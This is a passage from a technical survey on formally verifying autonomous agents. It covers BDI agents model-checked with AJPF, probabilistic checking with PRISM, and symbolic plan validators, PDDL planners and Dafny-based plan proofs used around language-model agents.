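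None of these experiments measured shortcuts directly while varying only the model's size, and newer models may well read symbols more accurately. For now, a hospital that upgrades its network has no good reason to assume that the meanings of its symbols have improved or even stayed the same. It has to compare the new network's symbols with labelled images, because the robot's success rate won't show whether the symbols are wrong.

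### Are calibrated bounds enough?

Better perception can make a robot both safer and more useful, because the network misses fewer people, a conformal shield has fewer possible states to allow for, and the robot gets stuck less often. But the premise "person in c ⇒ occupied(c)" is still an assumption about the world, even though its measured error is smaller.

Showing that the error is small also becomes harder as the network improves. To lower the upper end of a 95% interval for the miss rate to 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 369,000 independent images of occupied corridors with no misses. A larger network might well be that accurate, but the hospital would have to label a great many images to find out.

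A defender of calibrated bounds could reply that this standard is unreasonable, because engineers also rely on measured failure rates for brakes and motors, and a conformal bound rests on a theorem that applies to any network. Zheng and colleagues argue for including uncertainty in the contract between perception and planning, and cite state-dependent conformal bounds as one way to do it. The perception component should also report "unknown" when conditions fall outside its assumptions. The planner can then treat the symbols it receives as uncertain evidence instead of facts.

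This reply is persuasive for a robot that works in one building, can stop safely when it is uncertain, and is regularly checked against newly labelled images. The hospital could then decide whether the estimated risk of a collision is acceptable, as it does with other equipment. But the theorem assumes that future images resemble the calibration images, and a new route or new lamps can make that false without visible warning. Even when the assumption holds, the bound permits some errors, so it can't support the claim that the robot will never enter an occupied corridor.

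## Verified decisions in belief-desire-intention agents

The argument that the delivery robot never enters an occupied corridor had two premises, one about perception and one about the robot's decisions. Perception can only be measured, but for a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a computer can prove the premise about decisions by *model checking*, which tests a formal property on every possible run of the agent.

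In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) write agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification, and check them with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). AJPF runs the agent's actual code on a modified Java virtual machine, which can return to an earlier point in a run and try a different branch.

### A rule and a property

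A Gwendolen plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The hospital robot might have these two plans, slightly simplified:

```
+!at_ward : {B clear}  <- perf(close_drawer), perf(enter);
+!at_ward : {~B clear} <- *clear;
```

The goal of being at the ward triggers both plans. If the robot believes the corridor is clear, it closes its drawer and drives in. Otherwise, it waits until it believes the corridor is clear. The robot keeps trying its plans until it believes it is at the ward.

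The symbol ~B means only that the belief is absent. If the vision network crashes and reports nothing, the robot waits. Writing the first guard as "~B occupied" would make the robot more dangerous, because the guard would then let it enter when the network reports nothing.

AJPF's property language combines □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") with operators for what an agent believes (B), has as a goal (G), intends (I) and does (A). An agent intends something if it has the goal and has selected a plan for it. The corridor rule is

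□(A enter → B clear)

so whenever the robot enters, it believes that the corridor is clear. A property with an intention would be

□(B requested → ◇(I at_ward ∨ B at_ward))

If the robot believes that a nurse has requested a delivery, it eventually either intends to reach the ward or believes it is already there.

### Tracing the check

For the check, a small program replaces the sensors and supplies beliefs at random. AJPF follows every random choice. Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous and actions as taking time, so in their satellite tests the beliefs could change whenever the agent acted. For the corridor rule, the search goes like this:

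1. The robot starts with the goal `at_ward`. The environment either supplies the belief `clear` or doesn't.
2. Without `clear`, the robot waits. It hasn't entered, so the property holds so far.
3. With `clear`, the robot selects the first plan and closes its drawer. While it does so, the environment chooses again.
4. If the robot still believes `clear`, it enters and the property holds.
5. If the belief has disappeared, the robot enters anyway, because it tested the guard only when it selected the plan. The property fails, and AJPF returns this run as a counterexample.

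In the hospital, someone could have stepped into the corridor while the drawer was closing. The programmer can fix this by splitting the plan:

```
+!at_ward : {B clear, ~B shut} <- perf(close_drawer), +shut;
+!at_ward : {B clear, B shut}  <- perf(enter);
+!at_ward : {~B clear}         <- *clear;
```

The robot now tests the guard immediately before it enters, and AJPF finds no counterexample. The search ends even though the robot could wait forever, because AJPF stops following a branch when it reaches a state it has already explored. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes this technique, which is called state matching.

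Dennis and colleagues found errors of this kind in satellite control code that its developers had already tested in simulation and on physical hardware. Model checking revealed cases they had missed, in which information changed quickly. For example, a thruster that the agent had just fixed could be reported as broken again. The developers added plans to handle these cases.

### From beliefs to the world

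The proof establishes that the robot never enters a corridor unless it believes that the corridor is clear. Someone may still be there. Dennis and colleagues make this change deliberately, replacing "nothing bad ever happens" with a statement about the agent's beliefs:

□¬bad becomes □B ¬bad

They argue that a model of the complete robot and its surroundings would contain many assumptions that users of the proof might never notice. They also think the crucial question is whether an agent ever deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe, particularly when it replaces a human pilot or operator. This is a reasonable standard for judging a decision but a low one for a robot as a whole, because a robot that always believes the corridor is clear would meet it.

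They reach conclusions about the world by explicitly adding the missing assumptions. In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then assumed that the robot believes it sees the person exactly when both are in the same square, that it is always where it believes it is, and that the person doesn't move. A theorem prover derived from this that the robot finds the person. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two may never be in the same square at the same time.

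### Changing the perception network

The corridor check is a proof that places no constraints on the vision network's outputs, which here are beliefs. It covered every sequence of reports about whether the corridor is clear, so it still holds if the vision network is replaced.

The set of possible beliefs must stay the same, however. If the new network can also report "patient on a trolley" and the programmer adds plans that use this belief, AJPF has to run again. The plan library must stay fixed too. According to *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), programmers using BDI languages typically write the plans before the program runs, so a robot that learns plans or gets them from a language model will use plans that AJPF hasn't checked.

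Restrictions on the environment used in the check are easier to overlook. To save computing time, Dennis and colleagues ran one satellite check in which only one of three thrusters could break. Similarly, a hospital might assume that "clear" and "occupied" never arrive together, and a new network could violate that assumption without adding any beliefs. In their cruise-control example, Dennis and colleagues did allow the driver to brake and accelerate at once, noting that a faulty sensor might report this.

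Nowaczyk recommends a similar division of labour for agents built on generative models. The model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but explicit rules determine what the agent adopts. An "adoption filter" tests whether a candidate goal should become an intention, and an execution monitor checks that the circumstances still justify the intention. If the monitor tested the guard again before each action, it would address the mistake in the robot's first plan.

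### Satellites and cruise control

The satellites had to move into formation and switch to a spare fuel line if a thruster broke. These are some of the results, from a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Situation | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thruster can break | The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One thruster can break | The same, if repairs work | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
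| Three thrusters can break | It eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Four satellites change formation | The leader eventually believes they have moved from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

All four properties also rely on assumptions about the environment, for example that a request for a flight plan eventually produces one. The rows concern different properties, so they don't show exactly how the computation needed for checking grows. But Dennis and colleagues couldn't check the second property with three breakable thrusters, because the structure AJPF needed was too large to build in a reasonable time.

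In the cruise-control example, Dennis and colleagues connected their method to a proof about motion. Other researchers had used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that cars don't collide if they accelerate only when a certain inequality holds between their positions, speeds and braking limits. Dennis and colleagues' agent also tries to reach the speed limit and follows lane rules from the UK Highway Code. They proved that it accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

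The belief "safe" connects the two proofs. If the agent has this belief only when the inequality is true, the earlier result about collisions applies to the agent. A new perception network leaves both proofs intact, but someone has to show that its measurements are accurate enough for the agent to meet this condition.

### Vehicle platoons

AJPF can't reason about deadlines, which matter a great deal in traffic, so *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) splits the verification. In a platoon, a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically, about 5 metres apart. To join, a vehicle sends a request to the lead vehicle, which signals another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand, then automatic speed control takes over, followed by automatic steering.

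Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to prove that a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes the leader has agreed, and that it never switches to automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front. Checking the agent took around 12 hours.

The complete platoon would have been too much for AJPF. For two vehicles, they write the system as

S = V₁ ‖ A₁ ‖ Comms ‖ A₂ ‖ V₂

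where A is an agent, V is the rest of its vehicle and Comms carries the messages. They divide the requirements into φₐ, about what agents believe and do, and φₜ, about time. The proof that S satisfies both has two parts.

AJPF checks φₐ on each agent's real code in an environment without deadlines. For example, "the message arrives within three seconds" becomes "the message eventually arrives". Everything that can happen with the deadline can also happen without it, so a property that holds in every run without deadlines also holds in the real system. Each property concerns the beliefs of only one agent, so it remains true when the agents work together.

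Uppaal, a model checker that can handle clocks, checks φₜ on the complete platoon, with each agent reduced to its inputs and outputs. This reduction leaves the timing unchanged because Kamali and colleagues assume that the agents' reasoning is fast and has no timing constraints.

For a platoon of a leader and three other vehicles, Uppaal checked each group of properties in less than 3 seconds. It showed that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50, given engineers' estimates such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change. Kamali and colleagues left the analysis of the steering and speed controllers to control theory. They built the Uppaal model by hand, then used AJPF to check that the agent's code matched the model's behaviour apart from timing.

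This division lets engineers verify some upgrades quickly. If a new sensor network takes longer to confirm a lane change, they can repeat the short Uppaal check with the new times and keep the result of the 12-hour check. But the argument doesn't cover an agent whose reasoning includes a slow language model. It also requires that no property mix time and belief, which rules out "the robot believes within 0.2 seconds that someone is there", the property the hospital's motion controller needs.

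A follow-up paper, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018), adds reasoning about space. A vehicle first claims space in the new lane, then reserves it only if it decides the move is safe.

### A simulated Mars rover

Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, gave a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover a Gwendolen agent. The rover patrols three waypoints, skips any with high radiation, and should keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind. Four methods cover different parts of the system:

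| Part | Method | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | AJPF | If the rover drives to waypoint A, it eventually believes it is at A |
| Link between surroundings and agent | Dafny | The agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | Every command eventually gets a result |
| Assumptions about the surroundings | Monitors during operation | If wind and radiation readings are both below 5, the environment counts as "fine" |

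Cardoso and colleagues don't report state counts or run times. They also don't combine the four results into one theorem, which Kamali and colleagues did for platoons, but leave this to future work. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), a later paper on a rover, gives the agent a contract and uses AJPF to check that the agent's code meets the contract's guarantees.

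The monitors are the most useful part after an upgrade because they test during every mission whether the readings still satisfy the assumptions behind the Dafny proof. They could detect that a new sensor or network violates one of those assumptions, but not that a plausible reading is wrong.

### An agent that only stops the robot

BDI agents can also supervise unverified software. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) let ordinary navigation software drive a nuclear inspection robot and added a Gwendolen agent with a single plan. If the agent believes that an obstacle is too close (within 5 cm), it sends a stop signal and adds the belief "stopped". A separate program then replaces every driving command with zero speed, and a Dafny proof covers a model of that program. As in the Simplex architecture, engineers could replace the navigation software with a large neural policy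 without affecting the agent's proof or the Dafny proof.

The requirement was that the robot stop immediately, but AJPF has no notion of time. The property it checked is therefore weaker:

□(B too_close → ◇B stopped)

A robot that stopped only after hitting the obstacle would satisfy this property. So would one whose brakes had failed, because the plan adds the belief "stopped" without checking the wheels. The property may also hold trivially in the test environment. The code printed in the paper adds "stopped" at random but never adds "too close", and if the full version doesn't add it either, the property's condition is never true.

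The physical tests are better evidence that the robot stops. When Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles into its path in a laboratory, the robot stopped every time it detected one within the limit.

### Agents with probabilities

AJPF can show that something never happens, but not that it happens in 2% of runs. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can calculate such figures. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster extended AJPF to export its model of an agent to PRISM. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018) translate the agent program directly, which avoids AJPF's slow search.

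The LISA system describes the agent's state by its current beliefs, the latest changes to them and its progress through each plan. The programmer also specifies the probability of each sensor report and of each action succeeding. If every plan has a different triggering condition, the next state depends only on these probabilities, and the agent is a Markov chain. If one event can trigger several plans, the agent also has to choose between them, which makes it a Markov decision process. PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest probability of a given outcome over all possible choices.

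Izzo and colleagues tested LISA on a program for a mine-hunting boat with ten plans. They asked for the minimum probability that the boat completes its mission within 100 steps:

| Model | States | Time to build | Time to check | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 157,072 | 38 s | 2 s | 63.89% |
| Markov decision process | 270,268 | 38 s | 2 s | 63.57% |

These models have many more states than those of the satellite agents but took under a minute. But the percentages depend on the probabilities the programmer entered. The boat's program, for instance, sets a 60% probability that human operators tell the boat to continue after bad weather and a 40% probability that they tell it to abort.

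A new perception network usually changes such numbers. Suppose the hospital robot has to pass three corridors, and a delivery is on time only if the network correctly reports each one as clear. If it does so with probability r, independently each time, the delivery is on time with probability r³. For r = 98% this is 94%, and for r = 95% it is 86%. The robot's program and the structure of the model are the same in both cases, but the old percentage is wrong for the new network. Izzo and colleagues didn't test changed reliabilities. In an earlier LISA paper, *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016), the probability of bad weather is a named constant in the PRISM code, so changing it means editing one line and running the check again, though measuring the new value takes more work.

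Outdated probabilities are more dangerous if the agent uses them to make decisions. Izzo and colleagues suggest that an agent could run PRISM during its mission and pick the plan most likely to succeed. If the error rate for its vision network is out of date, the robot might choose the wrong corridor.

Researchers have also begun to apply probabilistic checking to language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes ProbGuard, which models recorded runs as a Markov chain, and AgentGuard, which learns a Markov decision process while the agent works. In both, even the structure of the Markov model comes from the neural component's behaviour, so a chain built from one language model's runs may not describe those of its successor.

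### Explaining a decision

A BDI agent chooses plans by explicit rules, so it can record why it chose each one. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a design that uses these records. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, and neural networks do only narrower jobs such as classifying images. All information goes to an "Explainer", which stores the raw sensor data, the beliefs derived from that data, and the plan each event triggered. They had not yet implemented the design.

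In one example, a rover inspects drums of radioactive waste. On its way to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. If the operator asks why, the Explainer looks up the belief and the rule, and reports that the sensors indicated an obstacle and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The agent then evaluates the instruction without moving, in a dry run, and reports that X is too close to a drum.

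Such an answer is faithful to the symbolic decision because the belief and guard it cites are the ones that selected the plan, and this remains true after the network is changed. But the record doesn't explain why the network detected an obstacle. Suppose the hospital robot waits for ten minutes outside an empty corridor. The trace correctly gives "no belief that the corridor is clear" as the reason, and if the system has stored the camera image, a technician can see that nobody was there. The technician still can't tell whether the network reacted to a shadow or a coat on a hook, because that depends on how its weights processed the image.

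The trace is still useful in an accident investigation because investigators can use it to distinguish a wrong decision from a wrong belief. It becomes less informative as the network takes over more of the reasoning. If a large model outputs only "safe to proceed", the explanation "I proceeded because I believed it was safe" is accurate but gives the investigator almost no information.

### How far the method scales

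If each of n beliefs can be present or absent, the environment can supply 2ⁿ combinations each time the agent perceives it. Ten beliefs give 1,024 combinations and twenty give about a million. The platooning agent was already near the limit of what AJPF could verify. Kamali and colleagues wanted to add two procedures for delayed messages, one to keep the platoon safe and one to dissolve it, but AJPF failed to verify any property with both in the program.

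Properties in AJPF also have to list every case. For the search robot, "the robot visits every square" had to be written as a list of nine squares, and a rule about 200 beds would need 200 entries. Faster computers and the export to other model checkers help, but each added belief still doubles the number of combinations. Model checking is similarly difficult for language-model agents. None of the studies in the *Toward Safe LLM Agents* survey applied it to realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may involve hundreds of planned actions.

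A more accurate network that outputs the same set of beliefs does not make the check larger. But larger networks can also recognise more kinds of things, and engineers will want the robot to use that information. They can keep the check small by letting the network use fine distinctions internally but output only a few beliefs, though this makes explanations less informative.

Properties about outcomes have a different limit, because proving them can require assumptions about the neural component. To prove that the antibiotics arrive, the hospital would have to assume that the motors work, that the corridor is eventually clear and that the network eventually reports it as clear. A new network might be so cautious that it never reports a clear corridor, so the proof doesn't automatically carry over.

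## Planners and plan validators around a language model

Programmers write a BDI agent's plans before it runs, so a model checker can examine them in advance. A language model can write a new plan for every request, which means that the check has to happen between the request and the first action. Researchers have tried three ways of dividing this work:

- The language model proposes a plan, and a symbolic validator checks it.
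- The model describes the problem in a formal planning language, and a classical planner searches for the plan.
- The model writes a plan with branches, like a small program, and a verifier tries to prove it safe before the agent does anything.

### What makes a plan valid

All of these designs need a domain model, a formal description of what each action requires and changes. In classical planning, a state s is the set of facts that are currently true. An action a has preconditions pre(a), facts it makes true, add(a), and facts it makes false, del(a). A plan a₁, …, aₙ is valid for a starting state s₀ and a goal G if

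pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every step i, where sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ), and
G ⊆ sₙ

The hospital robot's domain model might contain these actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check prescription | At cabinet | Prescription checked | – |
| Unlock drawer | At cabinet, prescription checked | Drawer open | Drawer shut |
| Take antibiotics | At cabinet, drawer open | Has antibiotics | – |
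| Shut drawer | At cabinet, drawer open | Drawer shut | Drawer open |
| Drive to ward | At cabinet, drawer shut | At ward | At cabinet |

The robot starts at the cabinet with the drawer shut, and it has to end up at the ward with the antibiotics. Suppose the language model proposes to check the prescription, unlock the drawer, take the antibiotics, drive to the ward and shut the drawer. The validator checks the plan step by step. The first three steps succeed, but driving requires "drawer shut", which unlocking the drawer made false. The validator rejects the plan and reports the missing precondition at step 4. The model then swaps the last two steps. The new plan is valid because every precondition holds and the final state includes both goals.

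The validator uses only the domain model, the starting state, the goal and the list of actions. If it accepts a plan, it has checked every condition in the definition of a valid plan. This guarantee holds whether the plan came from a small model, a frontier model or a random generator.

Suppose a cleaner has just mopped the ramp to the ward. The corrected plan is still valid because the domain model has no fact about wet floors, and the robot skids on the ramp. Engineers could add "ramp dry" as a precondition, but then a camera or a person has to supply that fact, and the model will still omit hazards that nobody thought to include. A more capable language model might detect the water and choose another route. The validator would accept either route, so any gain in safety here comes from the language model, which nobody has verified.

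### Proposing and checking

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop in which a language model generates a plan, a set of critics checks it, and a controller turns their feedback into the next prompt. "Hard" critics check correctness. For classical planning problems, a hard critic can be VAL, a standard program that validates plans much as in the hospital example. "Soft" critics assess matters such as style and may themselves be language models. The loop returns a plan only if every hard critic accepts it.

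The loop is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, which depends on the hard critics. It is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists, which depends on whether the language model eventually proposes one. If each proposal independently has a 10% chance of being valid, fifteen attempts produce at least one valid plan 79% of the time. If the chance is 50%, five attempts do so 97% of the time. A better model therefore makes the loop faster and more likely to succeed, but it doesn't make the loop sounder or guarantee completeness, since even a very good model may never propose a valid plan when one exists. Engineers who need completeness can run a classical planner when the attempts run out.

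Real attempts are not independent, because the model receives feedback and may repeat the same mistake. Kambhampati and colleagues report that a language model given feedback from the plan validator VAL solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld, a block-stacking domain, and 70% in a logistics domain within 15 rounds. It solved only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and facts. The plans VAL accepted in that version were just as valid, but there were far fewer of them.

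*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's reasoning before it has finished. At regular intervals, a copy of the model extracts facts from the reasoning so far, such as the next move in a maze, and ordinary code checks them while the original model continues. If the code finds a violation, the system discards everything the model has written since the extraction and resumes with feedback on the violation. After five failed corrections, it returns "No solution". On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, this method raised the completion rate of Qwen3-30B from 32% to 87%.

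Catching errors early saves work, but it makes the guarantee depend on a neural component. An answer is guaranteed to satisfy the rules only if that component extracted the facts correctly, so engineers have to test the extraction again when they change models. Tool calls are an exception, because an ordinary parser can read their names and arguments.

### Can language models plan without help?

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of ordinary Blocksworld problems without an example to follow, but none of 600 when the problems used misleading names. Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, so Kambhampati and colleagues inferred that the models were mostly retrieving familiar plans rather than working out new ones.

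Newer models have overturned the claim about ability. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some had up to 477 blocks and required more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. VAL checked every plan. In a second test, random strings replaced all the names:

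| Planner or model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best classical planner on problems with ordinary names and nearly matched it when the names were random. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, so memory may have helped. But in the four domains it never recognised, it lost only seven problems in total. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps.

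A validator is still needed because a language model's plan isn't guaranteed to be valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and it was much weaker in some domains than in others. In the domain about planetary rovers, for instance, it solved 16 of 45 problems, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu. A language model's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. The classical planners also needed far less computation, typically solving problems within seconds on a single processor core.

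In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions. Larger models were better at judging whether an action's preconditions hold and what the action changes, but hardly better at judging whether a goal can be reached or which facts must become true at some point in every plan that reaches it. If this holds for frontier models, which the study didn't test, upgrades will mainly reduce the errors that a validator already catches.

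Some systems send easy problems to a language model and hard ones to a planner. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that a decades-old planning heuristic estimates the length of the shortest plan very well. But a problem's difficulty for a language model also depends on the names used in it. In their Blocksworld test, renaming every predicate cut the share of valid plans from 67.5% to 40%, although the underlying problems were identical. Routing well depended more on calibrating the router to the particular language model than on the measure of difficulty. A hospital would therefore need to recalibrate its router after each model upgrade. If a validator checks every plan, a badly calibrated router wastes time but doesn't let an invalid plan through.

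### Leaving the search to a planner

The usual language for classical planners is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file describes the actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The robot's last action would look like this:

```
(:action drive_to_ward
  :precondition (and (at cabinet) (shut drawer))
  :effect (and (at ward) (not (at cabinet))))
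```

If engineers write the domain file, the language model only has to write the problem file. A sound planner then returns only plans that are valid for the two files. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that planners reliably expose missing objects, missing starting facts and inconsistent predicates in the problem file when they make the problem invalid or unsolvable. But if a nurse asks for antibiotics to be taken to bed 12 and the model writes "bed 2", the file is still well formed, and the planner returns a valid plan for taking them to the wrong patient.

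*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini et al., 2026) found many errors of this kind in very simple puzzles. Each puzzle was a straight corridor, drawn in text characters, with a player at one end, a goal at the other and a box in between. The only solution is to keep moving in one direction. The 80 corridors ranged in length from 5 to 100 and had four orientations. Without tools, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B became much less accurate when the solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues attribute this drop to counting errors that accumulate as the corridor gets longer.

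GPT-5-mini then received a domain file written by people, a program that checked its problem files, and a planner. The other models tested couldn't use these tools reliably. With them, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell more slowly as corridors got longer, but the improvement was modest. Only seven syntax errors occurred in four trials of the 80 corridors. Most failures came from well-formed files that described the wrong map. If the model counts 28 cells in a corridor of 30, the planner finds the best plan for 28 cells and the box stops short of the goal.

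Monti and colleagues suggest that their results reflect a fundamental limit on planning ahead. That seems too strong, because frontier models have since produced valid plans of several hundred steps. The input may explain part of the difference. Corrêa and colleagues gave their models PDDL files, which state the facts explicitly, so the models didn't have to count characters in a drawing.

A planner can help a lot when the language model translates the problem well. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and Shuai, 2026), a language model wrote, analysed and revised PDDL descriptions of 106 problems in four domains, and the planner found applicable plans for 89.6% of them. Language models that planned directly managed at most 74.5%, and earlier methods of generating PDDL only 45.3%, so using a planner with poor translations worked less well than using no planner.

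Accuracy also depends on how much the model has to translate. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals written by video-game testers, and all six were correct more than 92% of the time. On a benchmark that requires complete problem files, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports 24.8% accuracy for GPT-4o, an older model, even though 96.1% of its files had correct syntax.

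A model can also write a program that produces plans for a whole domain, as in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025). A validator can check those plans in the same way.

### Translating a plan for a model checker

It is riskier to let the language model write the domain model as well. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 plans in ordinary English, together with a description of the task. The language model translated each plan into a system of states and transitions, and the goal into a formula meaning "eventually, the goal is true". The model checker NuSMV then tested whether the system satisfied the formula. Ramani and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether each plan was valid:

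| Model | Method | No usable result | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model checker | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | Model checker | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% |

Adding the model checker made both models' answers less accurate. GPT-5 with the model checker judged about 89% of plans correctly, counting plans without a usable result as failures. GPT-5's direct judgements are also a strong counterexample to the 2024 position that language models can't verify plans, at least on this simplified task.

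The model checker's proof, which is the argument for using it anyway, applies only to the translated system. Some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. VAL's soundness doesn't depend on the language model because engineers can fix the domain model in advance. With the model checker, the language model writes both the system and the property, so each new language model's translations need fresh tests.

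### Proving a branching plan before execution

Many tasks need a plan with branches, because the right action depends on what a tool returns. In *Soteria*, a language model writes such a plan in a small programming language, and the verifier Dafny tries to prove it correct before the agent calls any tool. One example is a request to cancel a flight reservation. The airline's policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but only after the agent has confirmed that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. The model's first plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and cancels if the result is 24 or less, but otherwise refuses.

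At each point in the plan, the verifier keeps a formula Σ that describes all the values the plan's variables could have there. It uses this formula for three checks:

1. **Tool contracts.** Every call must satisfy the tool's precondition P. If the plan makes the call only under condition g, Dafny has to prove Σ ∧ g ⇒ P.
2. **Progress.** The plan must never get stuck. If the branches have conditions g₁, …, gₙ, Dafny has to prove Σ ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The cancellation plan passes, because the number of hours is always either at most 24 or more than 24. Soteria also rejects plans with steps that no run can reach.
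3. **Policy.** Every complete path through the plan must obey the airline's rules.

For the policy check, Soteria adds a "ghost state", data that exist only in the proof. It contains a step counter, a log of the relevant tool calls, and a record of which tool results each variable came from. The record of sources makes it possible to enforce a rule such as "the refund must be based on the reservation that the agent looked up". The rule about flown trips becomes an assertion at the end of every path:

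for every cancellation c in the log, there is a flight check f with
f.step < c.step, f.reservation = c.reservation and f.result = true

On the path that cancels the reservation, the log contains a cancellation but no flight check. The assertion is false, so Dafny rejects the plan, and the language model gets a message that identifies the broken rule and can then add the missing check. The planner has up to eight retries. Plans can also call smaller plans that Dafny has already verified, and the proof then uses only their contracts. In one comparison on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed with these smaller plans available, and 38 of 60 passed without them.

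The proof covers every tool result that the contracts allow, but it doesn't ensure that the agent follows the plan. The language model carrying out the steps may deviate, and some plans never pass all the checks. Soteria therefore also has a gate that blocks any call that would break a rule, and it shows the agent the plan's remaining steps so the agent can recover.

The tests covered 207 tasks from τ²-bench's airline and retail domains and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with files and documents. The table compares Soteria's success rate, which counts only tasks completed without a violation, with the best of four alternatives for each model:

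| Model | Airline, best alternative → Soteria | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Average success across the twelve comparisons rose from 27.5% to 46.9%. Soteria had no policy violations with any model, but the success rate varied greatly between models. One would expect this if safety comes from the symbolic part and usefulness depends on the language model.

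However, violations fell to zero only when the gate was switched on. Without it, verifying plans reduced violations on the airline tasks from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. The study didn't test the gate without a plan or compare Soteria with Agent-C, so it is unclear how much the proofs add to a good gate. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% of tasks with Soteria and 30.2% without any safeguards, although more than half of the runs without safeguards broke a rule. On airline tasks, Soteria raised the cost per task from $0.32 to $0.80.

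One advantage of a plan proof over a gate is that it can cover later obligations. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can't make the agent do this. Dafny can prove that every successful path through the plan includes the reading step, though the agent still has to carry it out.

Soteria verifies each new plan automatically, so engineers don't have to repeat any proofs by hand when they change the language model. The proofs assume that the tool contracts describe the tools accurately. The gate tests this assumption as the agent works and stops the run if a result breaks its contract. People also have to check the formalised policy rules. Formalising each benchmark's policy took a few hours, and the researchers found and corrected some wrongly encoded rules while auditing the results.

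### Long plans

When every action has a known effect, a validator can check even a long plan in a single pass, with one precondition check per step. Branches add much more work, because each tool call that can either succeed or fail may double the number of paths. Soteria reduces this work by combining all the paths that reach the same point into one formula. But it rejects plans that loop back to an earlier point, so it can't verify a plan such as "edit the code and run the tests until they pass".

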